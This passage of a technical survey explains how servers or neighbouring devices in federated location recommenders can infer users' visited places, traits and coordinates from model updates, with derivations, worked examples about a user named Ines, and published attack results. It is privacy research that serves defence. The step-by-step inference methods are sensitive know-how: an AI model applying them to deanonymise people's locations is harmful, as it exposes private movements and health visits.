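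Many models add a constant to each place's score, and the gradient for that constant equals this number, so the server can read its sign. Without the constants, the server can use the gradients for the rows of output weights. Each row's gradient is the same number multiplied by an internal summary of the user's trajectory that all rows share, so the gradient for the true next place points in the opposite direction from all the others. In some models, one table serves as both input and output, so every row changes and the server has to rely on the direction of each row's gradient.

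A real update usually covers many predictions. If the phone takes one step on 60 of them, the gradients for a place add up to

(total probability the model gave the place) − (number of times the user went there)

At the start of training, the model gives each of the 3,000 places a probability of about 1/3,000, which adds up to 0.02 over 60 predictions. A single visit to the clinic then produces a total of about −0.98, and three visits produce about −2.98. Later, the probabilities for Ines's home may add up to about the number of times she goes there, so the total for her home approaches zero and may turn positive. The clinic gets little probability until the model learns that she goes there, so its total stays clearly negative until then. The visits that are hardest to predict from other people's habits are therefore likely to remain visible longest.

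### Visited places among unvisited ones

Matrix factorisation place recommenders need examples of places a user has not visited. Check-ins record only visits, and a model trained on them alone could minimise its error by predicting that everyone goes everywhere. The phone draws unvisited places at random, commonly four for each visited place, and labels them 0 and the visited places 1. If Ines has been to 20 places, 100 rows of the shared embedding table change, and a server that picks one of those rows at random has a one in five chance of naming a place she visited.

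The unvisited places hide the visited ones less than they seem to if the phone draws a new set of unvisited places each round. If it draws 80 of the 2,980 unvisited places per round, only about two would be expected to appear in both of two given rounds, while all 20 visited places would appear in both.

Even a single update can separate the two groups. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Personalization*, describe a typical federated recommender that predicts a visit with probability σ(p·q). Here p is the user's private list of numbers, q is the place's row, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. With the logistic loss that they use, the gradient for a place's row is

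(σ(p·q) − y) · p

where y is 1 for a visited place and 0 for an unvisited one. The factor in brackets is always negative for a visited place and always positive for an unvisited one. After one training step, the gradients of all the visited places point in one direction and those of all the unvisited places in the other.

Suppose Ines's private list p is (0.6, −0.2), and the model gives both the clinic and the gym a probability of 0.3. The gradient for the clinic is −0.7 · p = (−0.42, 0.14), and for the gym it is 0.3 · p = (0.18, −0.06). Without p, the server cannot tell from one row which direction means a visit. But across the whole update, 20 rows point one way and 80 the other, and the server can identify the visited places because they are known to be the smaller group.

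The separation is exact only for a single unregularised step. With regularisation, the server must first subtract a known multiple of each row. With several steps, p changes between steps, so each row's total change combines slightly different versions of p. In models that pass p and q through a neural network, the direction of each gradient depends on the place as well as the user, so the gradients no longer share one direction.

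### What two updates add

The server can sometimes recover the exact value that the phone trained on. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2019) derived this in *Secure Federated Matrix Factorization* for ratings, such as star ratings for films. For check-ins, the "rating" is usually the 1 or 0 described above, so recovering it reveals whether the person visited a place. If the operator used the number of visits instead, recovering it would reveal how often Ines goes to her clinic.

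Call the rating for place j rⱼ, and let eⱼ = rⱼ − p·qⱼ be the error in the model's prediction. With a squared-error loss, and leaving out signs and constant factors, the phone sends

Gⱼ = eⱼ · p

The server knows Gⱼ and qⱼ. It does not know p, eⱼ or rⱼ, but it can find them in four steps:

1. Every Gⱼ is a multiple of the same list p, so the ratios between the numbers in Gⱼ equal the ratios between the numbers in p. The server therefore knows all of p except its overall scale, which is one unknown number.
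2. For any guess at that number, the server can divide Gⱼ by p to get the error eⱼ, and then calculate the rating as rⱼ = eⱼ + p·qⱼ.
3. The server knows the rule by which the phone updates its private list, p′ = p + c · Σⱼ eⱼ · qⱼ, where c depends on the learning rate. The same guess therefore also gives p′.
4. The phone's next update lets the server calculate the rating again, this time from G′ⱼ, p′ and the new row q′ⱼ. The rating has not changed, so the right guess must give the same answer both times.

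To illustrate the last step, suppose each list contains only one number and Ines has been to the clinic three times and nowhere else. The clinic's row is 0.5 in one round and 0.6 in the next. The phone sends 2.5 in the first round and about 2.616 in the second, and c is 0.1.

| Guess for p | Visits according to the first update | Visits according to the next update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.25 | 3.94 |
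| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.51 |

Only p = 1 gives the same answer twice. In practice, the server would find the value numerically, for example with Newton's method, which Chai and colleagues suggest. They argue that a solution must exist but do not prove that it is unique. False solutions should rarely remain, though, because each additional place in the update gives another equation for the same unknown.

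*Practical and Secure Federated Recommendation with Personalized Mask* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) restates the argument with regularisation included. There too, the server lacks only the rating and the old and new private lists, and has enough equations to solve for them. Both derivations assume that the phone takes one plain gradient step each time and sends it unencrypted. The two updates don't have to come from consecutive rounds. If the phone changes p only when it takes part in training, and Ines's history stays the same, the server can wait until it next picks her phone.

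Neural recommenders are too complicated for this kind of algebra, so attackers search for data that would reproduce the observed gradient, a method called gradient inversion. The search normally requires the whole model. In *Twice the Gradient, Twice the Privacy Risk in Federated Learning?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that it goes wrong when the user's embedding stays on the phone, because many different combinations of hidden embedding and training data fit a single gradient almost equally well. Their attack, MGradInv, requires the reconstructed data to fit gradients from several training steps at once. This reduced reconstruction errors, and it still clearly helped when the gradients were up to 230 steps apart. The attack worked best early in training and weakened as the model converged. Keeping the user embedding private therefore offers less protection against a server that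 stores old updates than against one that sees a single update.

An honest-but-curious server can carry out all of these attacks. *RAIFLE*, an attack on federated recommendation and search ranking, assumes a more aggressive server that manipulates the features of the items it shows to users. This manipulation makes it easier to reconstruct what each user interacted with.

### Guessing the visits after many local steps

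The derivations above do not show how well a server could identify visited places when phones train a neural network for many steps. Yuan, Yang and colleagues tested this in 2023 as a form of membership inference, which means deciding whether particular data was used in training. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that infer whether a person's history was in the training data from attacks that infer whether a single interaction, such as a visit, was. A federated server already knows which users took part, so only the second kind is useful to it.

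The standard score for such attacks is F1. It combines precision, the share of the named places that the user really visited, with recall, the share of the visited places that the attacker named:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If Ines has visited 20 places and the server lists 25, of which 15 are right, precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. When the server lists as many places as the user visited, all three are equal, so an F1 of 0.65 for Ines would mean that 13 of the 20 listed places are right.

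*Interaction-level Membership Inference Attack Against Federated Recommender Systems* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack in which the server first lists the rows that changed. The server knows the ratio of visited to unvisited items, so it labels the listed items at random in that ratio. It then trains a shadow model, an imitation of the user's model, on these labels, starting from the shared weights the phone received.

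Most of the labels are wrong or right only by chance, and the server uses distance to find the correct ones. If an item had the same label on the phone as in the imitation, its row should end up in a similar position in both models. The server holds fixed the labels of the closest fifth of the items, reshuffles the rest and trains again, until it has identified enough items. It doesn't know the user's private embedding at any point, so the imitation starts with a different one. To test the principle, Yuan and colleagues gave the server all but one of a user's labels and had it infer the last. It was right between 79.7% and 99.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

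The full attack, without known labels, produced these F1 scores on two neural recommenders. The second, LightGCN, builds part of a user's representation from the items the user chose.

| Dataset | Interactions per user | Neural collaborative filtering | LightGCN | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K (films) | 106 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Steam-200K (games) | 31 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
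| Amazon (phones and accessories) | 8 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

Each phone in this simulation made 20 passes through its data before sending an update, so the result does not depend on the server seeing the gradient from a single training step. The server needed the individual updates, the learning rate and the sampling ratio, all of which a server in plain federated learning has. Yuan and colleagues suggest that LightGCN leaks less because its private user embeddings capture more of what the model learns, leaving less in the shared place embeddings.

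They also compared their attack with a cruder one that sorts the uploaded rows into two clusters, which scored between 0.15 and 0.32. The cruder attack clusters the rows themselves, not the changes in them, so it doesn't test whether visited and unvisited items moved in opposite directions. Its scores therefore don't show that direction is useless after so many local steps.

Users with few interactions were more exposed, both within the film data and across the datasets, so occasional users of a check-in app may be at greater risk despite their short histories. The attack also improved in most cases when the server knew which items were in the most popular tenth. The popularity of places is easy to find out because map services publish visitor ratings and busy hours.

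The experiments used films, games and phone accessories, but the attack needs only item numbers and their rows, so it can run on a place recommender without modification. Places also have coordinates, which this attack does not use. If 19 of the places on a list are within walking distance of Ines's home or office and the twentieth is in another city, a server operator with a map has reason to doubt the twentieth.

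### Traits of the user

An update can also reveal a user's age group and gender. Zhang, Yuan and Yin (2022), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis on Federated Recommender System against Attribute Inference Attacks*, assumed a server that knows these traits for 10% of its users, perhaps because they volunteered the information. The server converts each update into an approximate gradient, trains a small neural network on the known users to predict traits from these gradients, and applies the network to everyone else. On MovieLens-100K, the attack reached an F1 score of 0.528 for three age groups and 0.677 for gender. With traits known for 20% of users, the scores rose to 0.560 and 0.708.

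These numbers are hard to apply to a place recommender because the model in the experiment took age, gender and occupation as inputs, alongside the user's history. The weights that process those inputs leaked the most, for the same reason a place table leaks. Only the weights for Ines's own age group and gender would receive a gradient, so a server could identify both by checking which gradients are zero, without a neural network. The other parts of the model also leaked, but their updates depended on the same inputs, so the experiment did not measure how much a history alone would reveal. Zhang and colleagues compared their results with random guessing, but always answering "male" would have been a harder baseline to beat, since about 71% of the people in MovieLens-100K are men.

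In a model without such inputs, the server would have to infer traits from the visits. It could recover a list of places and then apply classifiers like those that Zhong and colleagues trained on check-ins. *FedAU2* (2025) suggests that training user embeddings to hide a trait is not enough to prevent this, because the gradients that phones send can still reveal it.

### Attacks between neighbouring devices

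The systems without an averaging server, DCLR and MAC, expose users to one another. Long and colleagues designed an attack for a neighbour who wants to know where Ines has been. It works in five steps:

1. **Get a model to examine.** A DCLR neighbour already has Ines's model. A MAC neighbour has only her predictions on the public reference dataset, and trains a shadow model to match them as closely as possible, by minimising the sum of the squared differences.
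2. **Narrow the search by region.** The attacker divides the city into five regions. Every model in the system starts with place embeddings drawn from the same distribution, and training moves the rows of visited places away from it. The attacker measures how far the rows in each region have moved as a group, ranks the regions, and keeps those at the top until the differences level off.
3. **Find shadow sequences.** To test whether Ines has been to the clinic, the attacker would like to run her model on her own trajectory, but that never left her phone. It uses five anonymous sequences from other people who went to the clinic. If there are too few, it can take sequences that list only categories, such as "café, office, clinic", and fill in actual places no more than 5 kilometres apart.
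4. **Run the model.** The attacker feeds the shadow sequences into Ines's model and averages the resulting internal features.
5. **Classify the result.** A small neural network decides from these features whether she visited the clinic. The attacker trains it beforehand on a model of its own, where it knows which sequences were in the training data and which were not.

When a phone trains on a sequence that includes the clinic, the visit changes the clinic's row and the rows for the places before and after it. The attack uses all of these rows. Other people who attend the clinic may share some of these places with Ines, such as the pharmacy next door or the nearest station, so the attack can use their sequences to test several related rows at once. Adding more shadow sequences improved the attack only up to a point.

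Long and colleagues tested the attack on Foursquare and Weeplaces users in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, with no defence in place. They also adapted Yuan and colleagues' attack to use public sequences and compared the two. The table shows the F1 scores.

| System and dataset | Attack by Long and colleagues | Attack by Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DCLR, Foursquare | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| DCLR, Weeplaces | 0.64 | 0.32 |
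| MAC, Foursquare | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| MAC, Weeplaces | 0.54 | 0.32 |

Sharing predictions instead of models lowered the score by at most about 0.1 points, so a neighbour who has to build an imitation of the model does only a little worse.

The earlier attack's much better results in its own paper don't show that visits are harder to infer than film choices, because the two attackers had different tasks. Yuan and colleagues' server had to pick the correct fifth of a short list of changed rows, and random guessing scored about 0.20. Long and colleagues' attacker had to choose from thousands of places, and random guessing scored 0.04 on Foursquare and 0.08 on Weeplaces. A score of 0.3 is therefore a larger improvement on chance than it looks, and 0.6 is a serious leak. At 0.6, if precision and recall are about equal, about 60% of the places the attacker names are correct, and it finds about 60%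 of the places the user visited.

The attacker has considerable help because it already holds 15% of all the check-in sequences in the dataset, which the researchers chose so that every place appears at least once. These sequences come from the same cities and app as the target's. Someone could assemble similar data from the public collections, but it would be years older than the check-ins on a phone today and would lack new places. The attacker also has the fewest sequences for the rarest places. A place with only ten check-ins would typically appear in one or two of the known sequences, so the attacker would have to build the other three or four from categories.

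The "physical trajectory inference attack" produces a set of visited places without their order or times, so it does not recover a trajectory despite its name. For Ines, the set might be 212, 1540 and 2871, which reveals the clinic but not her Tuesday appointments. Without times, the attacker also cannot use the night-time rule to find her home. The finding that four points single out 95% of people does not directly apply, because each of those points included the hour. But a set may contain far more than four places, and someone who knows where Ines works could still check whose set includes her office.

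### Item embeddings that revealed little

A recent experiment with uploaded item embeddings found a much smaller leak. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FedCRF*, built a federated recommender for online shops and tested an attacker who intercepts the embeddings the shops upload. For each product, the attacker finds the products with the most similar embeddings and guesses that the same people bought it. The F1 scores ranged from 0.009 to 0.054, and the researchers concluded that FedCRF protects users effectively.

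The difference arises mainly because each participant in FedCRF is a whole shop or product category, with between about 14,000 and 39,000 users. An embedding that leaves the shop reflects all its customers together, while an update from Ines's phone reflects only her. The shops also keep the embeddings tied to product numbers to themselves and share only representations based on product descriptions, which can be similar even for two saucepans with no buyers in common.

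The attacker on FedCRF also has a harder task, because it starts from a product and has to pick out the buyers from thousands of people. In Yuan and colleagues' attack, the server knows whose update it is reading and tries to infer which items that person chose. In the kitchenware data, an average product had about 14 buyers among 18,028 users, so naming 14 people at random would give an F1 of about 0.0008. The attack's best F1 there was 0.013, which is low but roughly 17 times better than chance. Some of that advantage comes from already knowing who bought similar products, which the method assumes the attacker does.

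In a comparable arrangement for places, a hotel chain, a taxi company and a restaurant guide might train together, each on its own customers' data, and exchange only representations of the places' descriptions. The clinic's representation would then reveal very little about Ines. But each company would hold its customers' raw location histories, which training on phones is meant to avoid.

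## Recovering coordinates from one gradient

When a model takes latitude and longitude as input, the server has to work out which coordinates would have produced the gradient it received, because there are no table rows to compare. It can recover the coordinates exactly if the gradient comes from a single data point. If the gradient comes from a batch, the server gets a weighted average of the points, which may be close to the person's home or far from anywhere they have been.

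### Searching for data that fit the gradient

Most gradient inversion attacks build on a method from Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. The server sent out the model, so it can calculate the gradient for any data it makes up. The attack has four steps:

1. Invent a random input x′ and a random answer y′.
2. Calculate the gradient that this invented data would produce.
3. Measure how far it is from the gradient the phone sent.
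4. Change x′ and y′ slightly to reduce the distance, and go back to step 2.

Ordinary training holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights, while this search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the data. If G is the gradient from the phone and G(x′, y′) is the gradient of the invented data, the server looks for the x′ and y′ that minimise

‖G(x′, y′) − G‖²

Zhu and colleagues recovered small images almost pixel for pixel and sentences almost word for word. Batches were harder, partly because the order of the examples doesn't affect the gradient. Eight images have 40,320 possible orders that fit equally well, so it was hard for the search to settle on one. Changing one example at a time solved this, although larger batches still took longer.

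Zhu and colleagues wrote that the attack can happen at any time during training, but all their experiments used randomly initialised weights, so they tested it only on untrained models.

### One data point

Recovering a location means recovering only two numbers, compared with 3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. If the gradient comes from a single location and the model's first layer has a bias (a constant added to each neuron's input), the server can calculate the coordinates directly, without a search.

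Each neuron in the first layer calculates

a = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + b

where x₁ and x₂ are the coordinates, w₁ and w₂ are weights, and b is the bias. The later layers see only what the neuron makes of a. Let g be the rate at which the model's error changes with a. Raising b by a tiny amount raises a by the same amount, and raising w₁ by that amount raises a by x₁ times as much. The three gradients are therefore

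∂loss/∂b = g, ∂loss/∂w₁ = g·x₁, ∂loss/∂w₂ = g·x₂

Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient removes g and leaves x₁ and x₂.

Suppose the model measures coordinates in kilometres east and north of Ines's home, and her phone trains on one measurement. For one neuron, it sends a gradient of 0.05 for the bias and gradients of 0.20 and 0.05 for the two weights. The server divides the weight gradients by the bias gradient and gets (4, 1), so the measurement was taken 4 km east and 1 km north of her home, at the clinic. The server can do this without the answer that the phone trained on. Every neuron with a nonzero bias gradient gives the same location, so the server can check the result against other neurons. Real models rescale coordinates first, but phones have to do this in the same way to train a shared model, so the server can normally reverse it.

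If the bias were left out, the server could still tell from 0.20 and 0.05 that Ines was four times as far east as north, which puts her somewhere on one line across the map.

### A batch of points

A phone usually trains on many measurements at once and sends the average of their gradients. The same division then gives

x̂ = Σᵢ gᵢxᵢ ÷ Σᵢ gᵢ

where xᵢ is the location of measurement i and gᵢ is its value of g. This is a weighted average of the locations. Bakopoulou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Location Leakage in Federated Signal Maps*, proved that it is also the location that gradient inversion finds when it looks for one point to explain the whole batch. The proof requires a first layer with biases and a bias gradient that is not zero.

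The size of gᵢ depends mostly on how wrong the model was about measurement i, and its sign can depend on whether the prediction was too high or too low. Suppose Ines's phone took three measurements at home and one at the clinic. If we count only the distance east of her home, the locations are 0, 0, 0 and 4 km.

| Weight of each home point | Weight of the clinic point | Σ gᵢxᵢ | Σ gᵢ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
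| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 km |
| 1 | 3 | 12 | 6 | 2 km |
| 1 | −2 | −8 | 1 | −8 km |

With equal weights, the result is the plain average, 1 km from her home. If the model's error was much larger for the clinic, the result moves towards the clinic. In the last row, the errors have opposite signs and nearly cancel, which puts Ines 8 km west of her home, although she never went west. At a clinic weight of −3, the weights would sum to zero and the division would be impossible. If all the weights have the same sign, the result stays among the places she visited.

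The formula applies to one neuron at a time, and different neurons can give the same measurement different weights. With the common ReLU activation, a neuron outputs zero for some inputs, and those inputs drop out of its average. A single location fitted to the whole gradient is therefore a compromise between the neurons' averages. An LSTM uses the same input weights at every step, so dividing its gradients also gives a weighted average of the points in the trajectory.

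The distance between the reconstructed location and the plain average x̄ is

‖Σᵢ (gᵢ − ḡ)(xᵢ − x̄)‖ ÷ (B · |ḡ|)

where B is the number of measurements and ḡ is the average weight. In the last row of the table, ḡ is 0.25 and the formula gives 9 km, the distance from −8 to 1. The error is zero if all the weights are equal or all the measurements come from one spot, and it can become very large when ḡ is close to zero.

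Bakopoulou and colleagues also derived an upper limit on this error:

error ≤ Σᵢ ((gᵢ − ḡ)² + ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²) ÷ (2B · |ḡ|)

For the same row, the limit is about 9.4 km, only slightly above the true error. A second limit uses the spread of the measured signal strengths instead of the spread of the weights, so it shows more directly how the user's data affects the attack. It assumes that gradients change smoothly with the data, which is not strictly true of a network with ReLU. A higher limit allows a larger error but does not guarantee one, so the effect of spreading out the locations needed testing.

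### The attack on signal-strength maps

Bakopoulou, Yang and colleagues reported the tests in the journal version of the same paper. Their model predicts mobile signal strength from latitude and longitude. Network operators need these predictions to find gaps in coverage, and they buy many of the measurements from companies whose software runs inside games and other apps. The researchers trained a separate model for each mobile mast. Each phone trains only on the measurements it took since the last round, then sends its update.

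Most of the results come from a university campus of about 3 km², where students and staff carried seven devices for four months and collected 169,295 measurements. The researchers chose the mast with the most data and ran the attack on the person with the most measurements there. They knew where this person lived and worked, so they could check whether it found both places.

The attack minimises the cosine distance between the real and invented gradients instead of the squared distance, so it compares their directions and ignores their lengths. It starts from a guessed location and the average signal strength, which a server could find from public measurements. In one week-long example, the search came within 20 metres of the batch's average location after 500 steps. Across the weekly batches, with one training step per round as in FedSGD, the reconstructed locations were on average less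 than 30 metres from the batches' average locations.

This figure doesn't measure how far the batch average is from the places the person visited. The researchers measured that with the earth mover's distance. If the real locations are piles of earth, this distance is the least work needed to reshape them into the reconstructed ones, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by the distance it moves. In the example with Ines, an attack that recovered the average exactly would place everything at 1 km. Three-quarters of the earth would have to move 1 km and one quarter 3 km, so the earth mover's distance would be 1.5 km despite the exact recovery.

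| Time covered by each batch | Average measurements per batch | Earth mover's distance | Error in predicted signal strength (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 79 | 5.3 | 5.16 |
| One day | 817 | 6.4 | 4.91 |
| One week | 3,492 | 7.6 | 4.93 |
| Random guesses on campus | n/a | 21.3 | n/a |

The distances in the table are only useful for comparison with each other. They can't be in metres, because moving random points onto one person's home and office would take far more than 21 metres per point on a campus that size. At all three intervals, the server's reconstructions were much closer to the person's real locations than random guesses were. The hourly reconstructions clustered around the person's home, in graduate housing on one side of the campus, and their workplace on the other.

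### How much one person's data can show

Dividing the gradients is ordinary calculus and works for any model with a suitable first layer. How close the recovered location is to someone's home depends on their habits, and there is little evidence on this. The table covers one person at one mast, and the researchers chose that person for having the most data. The weekly results include only 11 reconstructed locations. Someone who travels between several towns for work, or whose phone takes a measurement only a few times a day, might be harder or easier to locate.

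The attack also used information a real server would not have, because by default its search started from the true batch average with random noise added. This probably made little difference on the campus. When the researchers tried 20 random starting points for one week's data, all led to the same place. Starting the first round from the centre of the campus, and each later round from the previous round's result, worked about as well. A server can also use its knowledge of how people move to combine the results of many rounds.

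The scoring is a bigger concern where the attack often fails. If a reconstructed location fell outside the campus, the researchers counted the attempt as failed and left it out of the earth mover's distance. A server could apply the same rule, since it knows which area a mast covers. But the distance then covers only successful attempts, so it can look good even when very few succeed. With one training step per round on the campus, almost no attempts failed, so the exclusion has little effect on the figures in the table.

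The attack did much worse on the second dataset, Radiocells, which contains measurements that volunteers around London uploaded in 2017, without user IDs. To get long enough histories, the researchers joined uploads from the same type of device if they started and ended within a mile of each other, so one "user" may be several people. The target user had about 50 measurements a week over 26 weeks. Even with a single training step per round, 65% of attempts failed, and the successful ones had an earth mover's distance of 17.1, compared with about 34 for random guesses.

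### Long intervals and local training

Short intervals between updates expose more because people stay in one place for hours at a time. On a Tuesday, Ines spends 14 hours at home, seven at work and three at the clinic. If her phone measures the signal at a steady rate and all the weights are equal, the average for the day is about 1.7 km east of her home, at a spot she only passes on her commute. If the phone sends an update every hour, three of the 24 averages are at the clinic.

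Longer intervals did not reduce accuracy in this experiment, and the daily and weekly models predicted signal strength slightly better than the hourly one. But Bakopoulou and colleagues report that the campus target's home and workplace were still visible with weekly batches. An average can be close to a place only if that place dominates the batch, and this person's measurements were heavily concentrated around home. Someone who works from home could send one update a month and still reveal their address. Privacy depends on how spread out the locations are rather than on the number of measurements, so a phone can protect its user by training on a deliberately scattered selection.

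Taking several training steps before each update, as in FedAvg, makes the attack harder, but the server can still recover a weighted average of the locations. With plain gradient descent, each step changes the bias in proportion to Σ gᵢ and the weights in proportion to Σ gᵢxᵢ. Dividing the total change in a weight by the total change in the bias therefore gives an average in which each measurement is weighted by the sum of its gᵢ over all the steps. However, the model learns from the batch during those steps, so errors shrink or change sign, the measurements are weighted unevenly, and results like the −8 km in the example become more likely. A search that looks for a single gradient is also harder because no single gradient produced the update.

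On the campus data, the researchers tried batches of 20 and five passes through each week's measurements, or roughly 870 steps per update. This raised the earth mover's distance from about 7.6 to 9.7 and caused more attempts to fail. More passes also cut the model's prediction error from 6.25 to 4.75 decibels. The researchers call the protection moderate because the person's home and workplace could still appear in the results.

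### Why leakage falls as a model converges

Training makes the model's errors smaller and balances those that remain. Signal readings are noisy, so even a well-trained model predicts some too high and others too low. The individual gᵢ are then not zero, but their sum is close to zero, as in the last row of the example with Ines. The server divides by this sum, so the result can land almost anywhere.

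Bakopoulou and colleagues tested this by training on the same week of data for about 20 rounds. After round 9, the gradients were close to zero and the attack became less accurate. In the worst case, its estimate was 1 km from the batch's average location, on a campus less than 2 km across if roughly square. This casts doubt on Zhu and colleagues' claim that the attack works at any point in training.

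Phones in real use would probably stay exposed for longer than this test suggests. The test repeats one person's data every round, so the model can fit that person almost perfectly, which brings the gradient close to zero. A model trained on many people settles where their gradients cancel out, and Ines's own gradient may still be far from zero at that point. It would also grow again whenever she went somewhere the model predicted badly, such as a clinic with thick walls.

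The London data gives some support to the idea that other people's movements affect the attack's accuracy. The server still sees the target's update separately, so other users affect it only by changing the model that the target's phone receives. With several local steps per round, the attack on the target alone had an earth mover's distance of 24.1. Adding one user with similar movements made the attack less accurate, with distances between 26.2 and 29.3. Adding a user who moved differently made it slightly more accurate, at 23.0, as did adding one large "user" made from most of the remaining uploads, at 22.5. The researchers' explanation is that people with different habits keep the model from converging.

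These differences are weak evidence, though. At least 90% of the attempts failed in every case, so a typical run of 26 weekly batches produced only one to three successful locations. With a single step per round, adding the same dissimilar user increased the distance from 17.1 to 18.0 instead of reducing it.

In another kind of model, the leak shrank with training but did not disappear. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry-Aligned Differential Privacy for Location-Safe Federated Radio Map Construction*, studied maps that divide a city into squares and learn the height of the obstacles in each one. A phone's measurements depend only on the squares between it and the transmitter, so the gradients for all other squares are zero. Among the squares that do count, gradients tend to be larger near the phone. The attacker takes an average of the squares' positions, weighted by the size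 of each gradient:

estimated location = Σₘ |Gₘ|^ν · cₘ ÷ Σₘ |Gₘ|^ν

where cₘ is the centre of square m, Gₘ is its gradient, and ν controls how strongly the largest gradients dominate. All the weights are positive, so the result can't land outside the map. On synthetic city data, the typical error was 7 to 9 metres in the first pass through the data, 17 to 23 metres at the hundredth and 27 to 31 metres at the two-hundredth. An error of 30 metres is still small enough to pick out a building. With real signals, where reflections and people's bodies also affect the strength, the errors might be larger.

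### The assumptions behind stronger attacks

Many impressive demonstrations of gradient inversion gave the attacker information that a real server might not have. In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found that a leading attack on images assumed the attacker knew both the correct label of every image and the batch normalisation statistics, which are the averages and variances that some networks use to rescale values within each batch. Phones do not need to share these statistics. Without the exact statistics, the attack could no longer produce a recognisable version of a single high-resolution image, and small images in batches of 16 lost detail. Removing the labels also made the reconstructions worse.

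Neither objection weakens attacks on coordinates much. Huang and colleagues themselves note that shallow networks can do without batch normalisation, and the campus model had only two hidden layers. Dividing the gradients works without labels, and the search on the campus data estimated the signal strength along with the location. The harder requirement for a location attack is that the person's measurements in a batch lie close together.

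Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, tested a wider range of attacks, mostly on images. They concluded that searching for data whose gradient matches is the most practical attack because it needs no extra information, but that it performs poorly. Training for several local steps was enough to resist it, and well-trained models leaked less because different images produced more similar gradients. They advise operators to use larger batches and more local steps. For location data, a larger batch helps only if it covers more places. If Ines's phone takes 79 measurements in an hour at the clinic, their average location is the clinic, and it would still be the clinic with 790 measurements taken there.

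Guo and colleagues also tested attacks in which a malicious server alters the model. These attacks recovered data well, but the researchers considered them impractical because phones could easily detect the changes.

In *No More Guessing* (April 2026), Diana, Xu and colleagues presented a malicious attack that makes this dismissal harder to justify. The attack changes only the values of the model's weights, not its structure. They argue that the altered weights can be made to look realistic, although their experiments assume that phones accept whatever they receive.

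Their main aim was to let an attacker know when it has succeeded. Errors are harder to spot in a reconstructed row of numbers than in a reconstructed photograph, because wrong numbers can still look plausible. A reconstructed location 8 km west of Ines's home may be an ordinary street, so the server cannot tell from the location alone that she was never there.

The attack works because a ReLU neuron averages only the records that activate it. The server chooses weights that divide the possible records into slices, then compares neurons to find each slice's contribution to the gradient. In later rounds, the server subdivides the slices, and a mathematical test shows when a slice has only one record left. Dividing the gradients then gives that record exactly. On census data, the attack recovered all 2,048 records of one participant in 11 rounds and confirmed them in the twelfth, with no false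 records.

That experiment used one training step on all the data per round. With several local steps, the attack recovered between about 260 and 860 of 1,024 records after 30 rounds, along with some false ones. More passes through the data generally made the attack less successful, but even the least successful case recovered the exact values of about a quarter of the records. Local training therefore offers much less protection against a server that alters the model than against one that only reads the updates.

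The attack would not work directly on the campus model because it needs the same records in successive rounds, and the campus phones trained on each batch of measurements in only one round. The test for whether a slice holds a single record is also unreliable when the only inputs are two coordinates. It assumes that the records in a slice are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, which is impossible for three records with two coordinates each. A slice that still contained several places could therefore pass the test. A malicious server might still separate the places, but it could not be sure it had done so correctly. A model that also takes in the time, speed and type of phone gives the test more values per record, so adding inputs to improve predictions could also make the attack's results easier to confirm.

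## Reconstructing a trajectory from successive updates

A server that receives an update from Ines's phone every hour can compare results from successive rounds. People generally cannot cross a city in a minute, keep returning to the same few places, and mostly travel along roads. Researchers call such background knowledge a mobility prior. An attacker can use it to choose a good first guess, reject impossible results and combine several weak estimates into a better one.

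To combine updates from different rounds, the server must identify which ones came from the same phone. It can already do this in plain federated learning, and removing account names may not prevent it. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning* (2026), a study of vehicles that train on motion-sensor data, warns that a server can match updates to individual vehicles by analyzing the updates themselves.

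### How ST-GIA works

Zheng and colleagues designed an attack called ST-GIA, short for spatiotemporal gradient inversion attack, for models that predict the next point in a trajectory from coordinates and times. It adds three pieces of movement knowledge to the basic search by Zhu and colleagues, usually known as DLG:

1. **Choose a first guess.** In round 1 the attacker starts from random locations. In every later round it starts from the locations it recovered in the round before.
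2. **Match the gradient.** The attacker adjusts the guess as in DLG, using squared distance.
3. **Move to the nearest road.** Whenever an adjustment puts a point off the road network, the attacker moves it to the closest point on a road.
4. **Average the recoveries.** The phone trains on the same point in several rounds, so the attacker recovers it several times and takes the mean.

Averaging works if the errors differ from round to round. Suppose the server recovers Ines's clinic, 4 km east and 1 km north of her home, three times, and gets (4.3, 0.9), (3.8, 1.3) and (4.0, 0.8). These estimates are between 200 and 360 metres off, but their mean is (4.03, 1.0), only about 30 metres from the clinic. If all three were 300 metres too far east, the mean would be too. Starting each search from the previous result (the first step) makes shared errors more likely, so it can make averaging (the fourth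 step) less effective.

### Results over 50 rounds

Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on data from New York, Tokyo and Gowalla. They randomly chose 100 users from each dataset, took points roughly ten minutes apart, and counted a recovery as successful if it fell within 500 metres of the true location. The table shows the success rates for New York and Gowalla. The paper reports similar findings for Tokyo but doesn't give the figures.

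| Round | New York, DLG | New York, ST-GIA | Gowalla, DLG | Gowalla, ST-GIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.1% | 89.5% | 28.1% | 56.2% |
| 10 | 68.7% | 82.5% | 25.2% | 53.1% |
| 20 | 53.1% | 76.1% | 21.8% | 31.2% |
| 30 | 46.4% | 70.9% | 17.3% | 25.0% |
| 40 | 33.2% | 59.3% | 19.1% | 22.6% |
| 50 | 26.9% | 42.5% | 15.3% | 18.7% |

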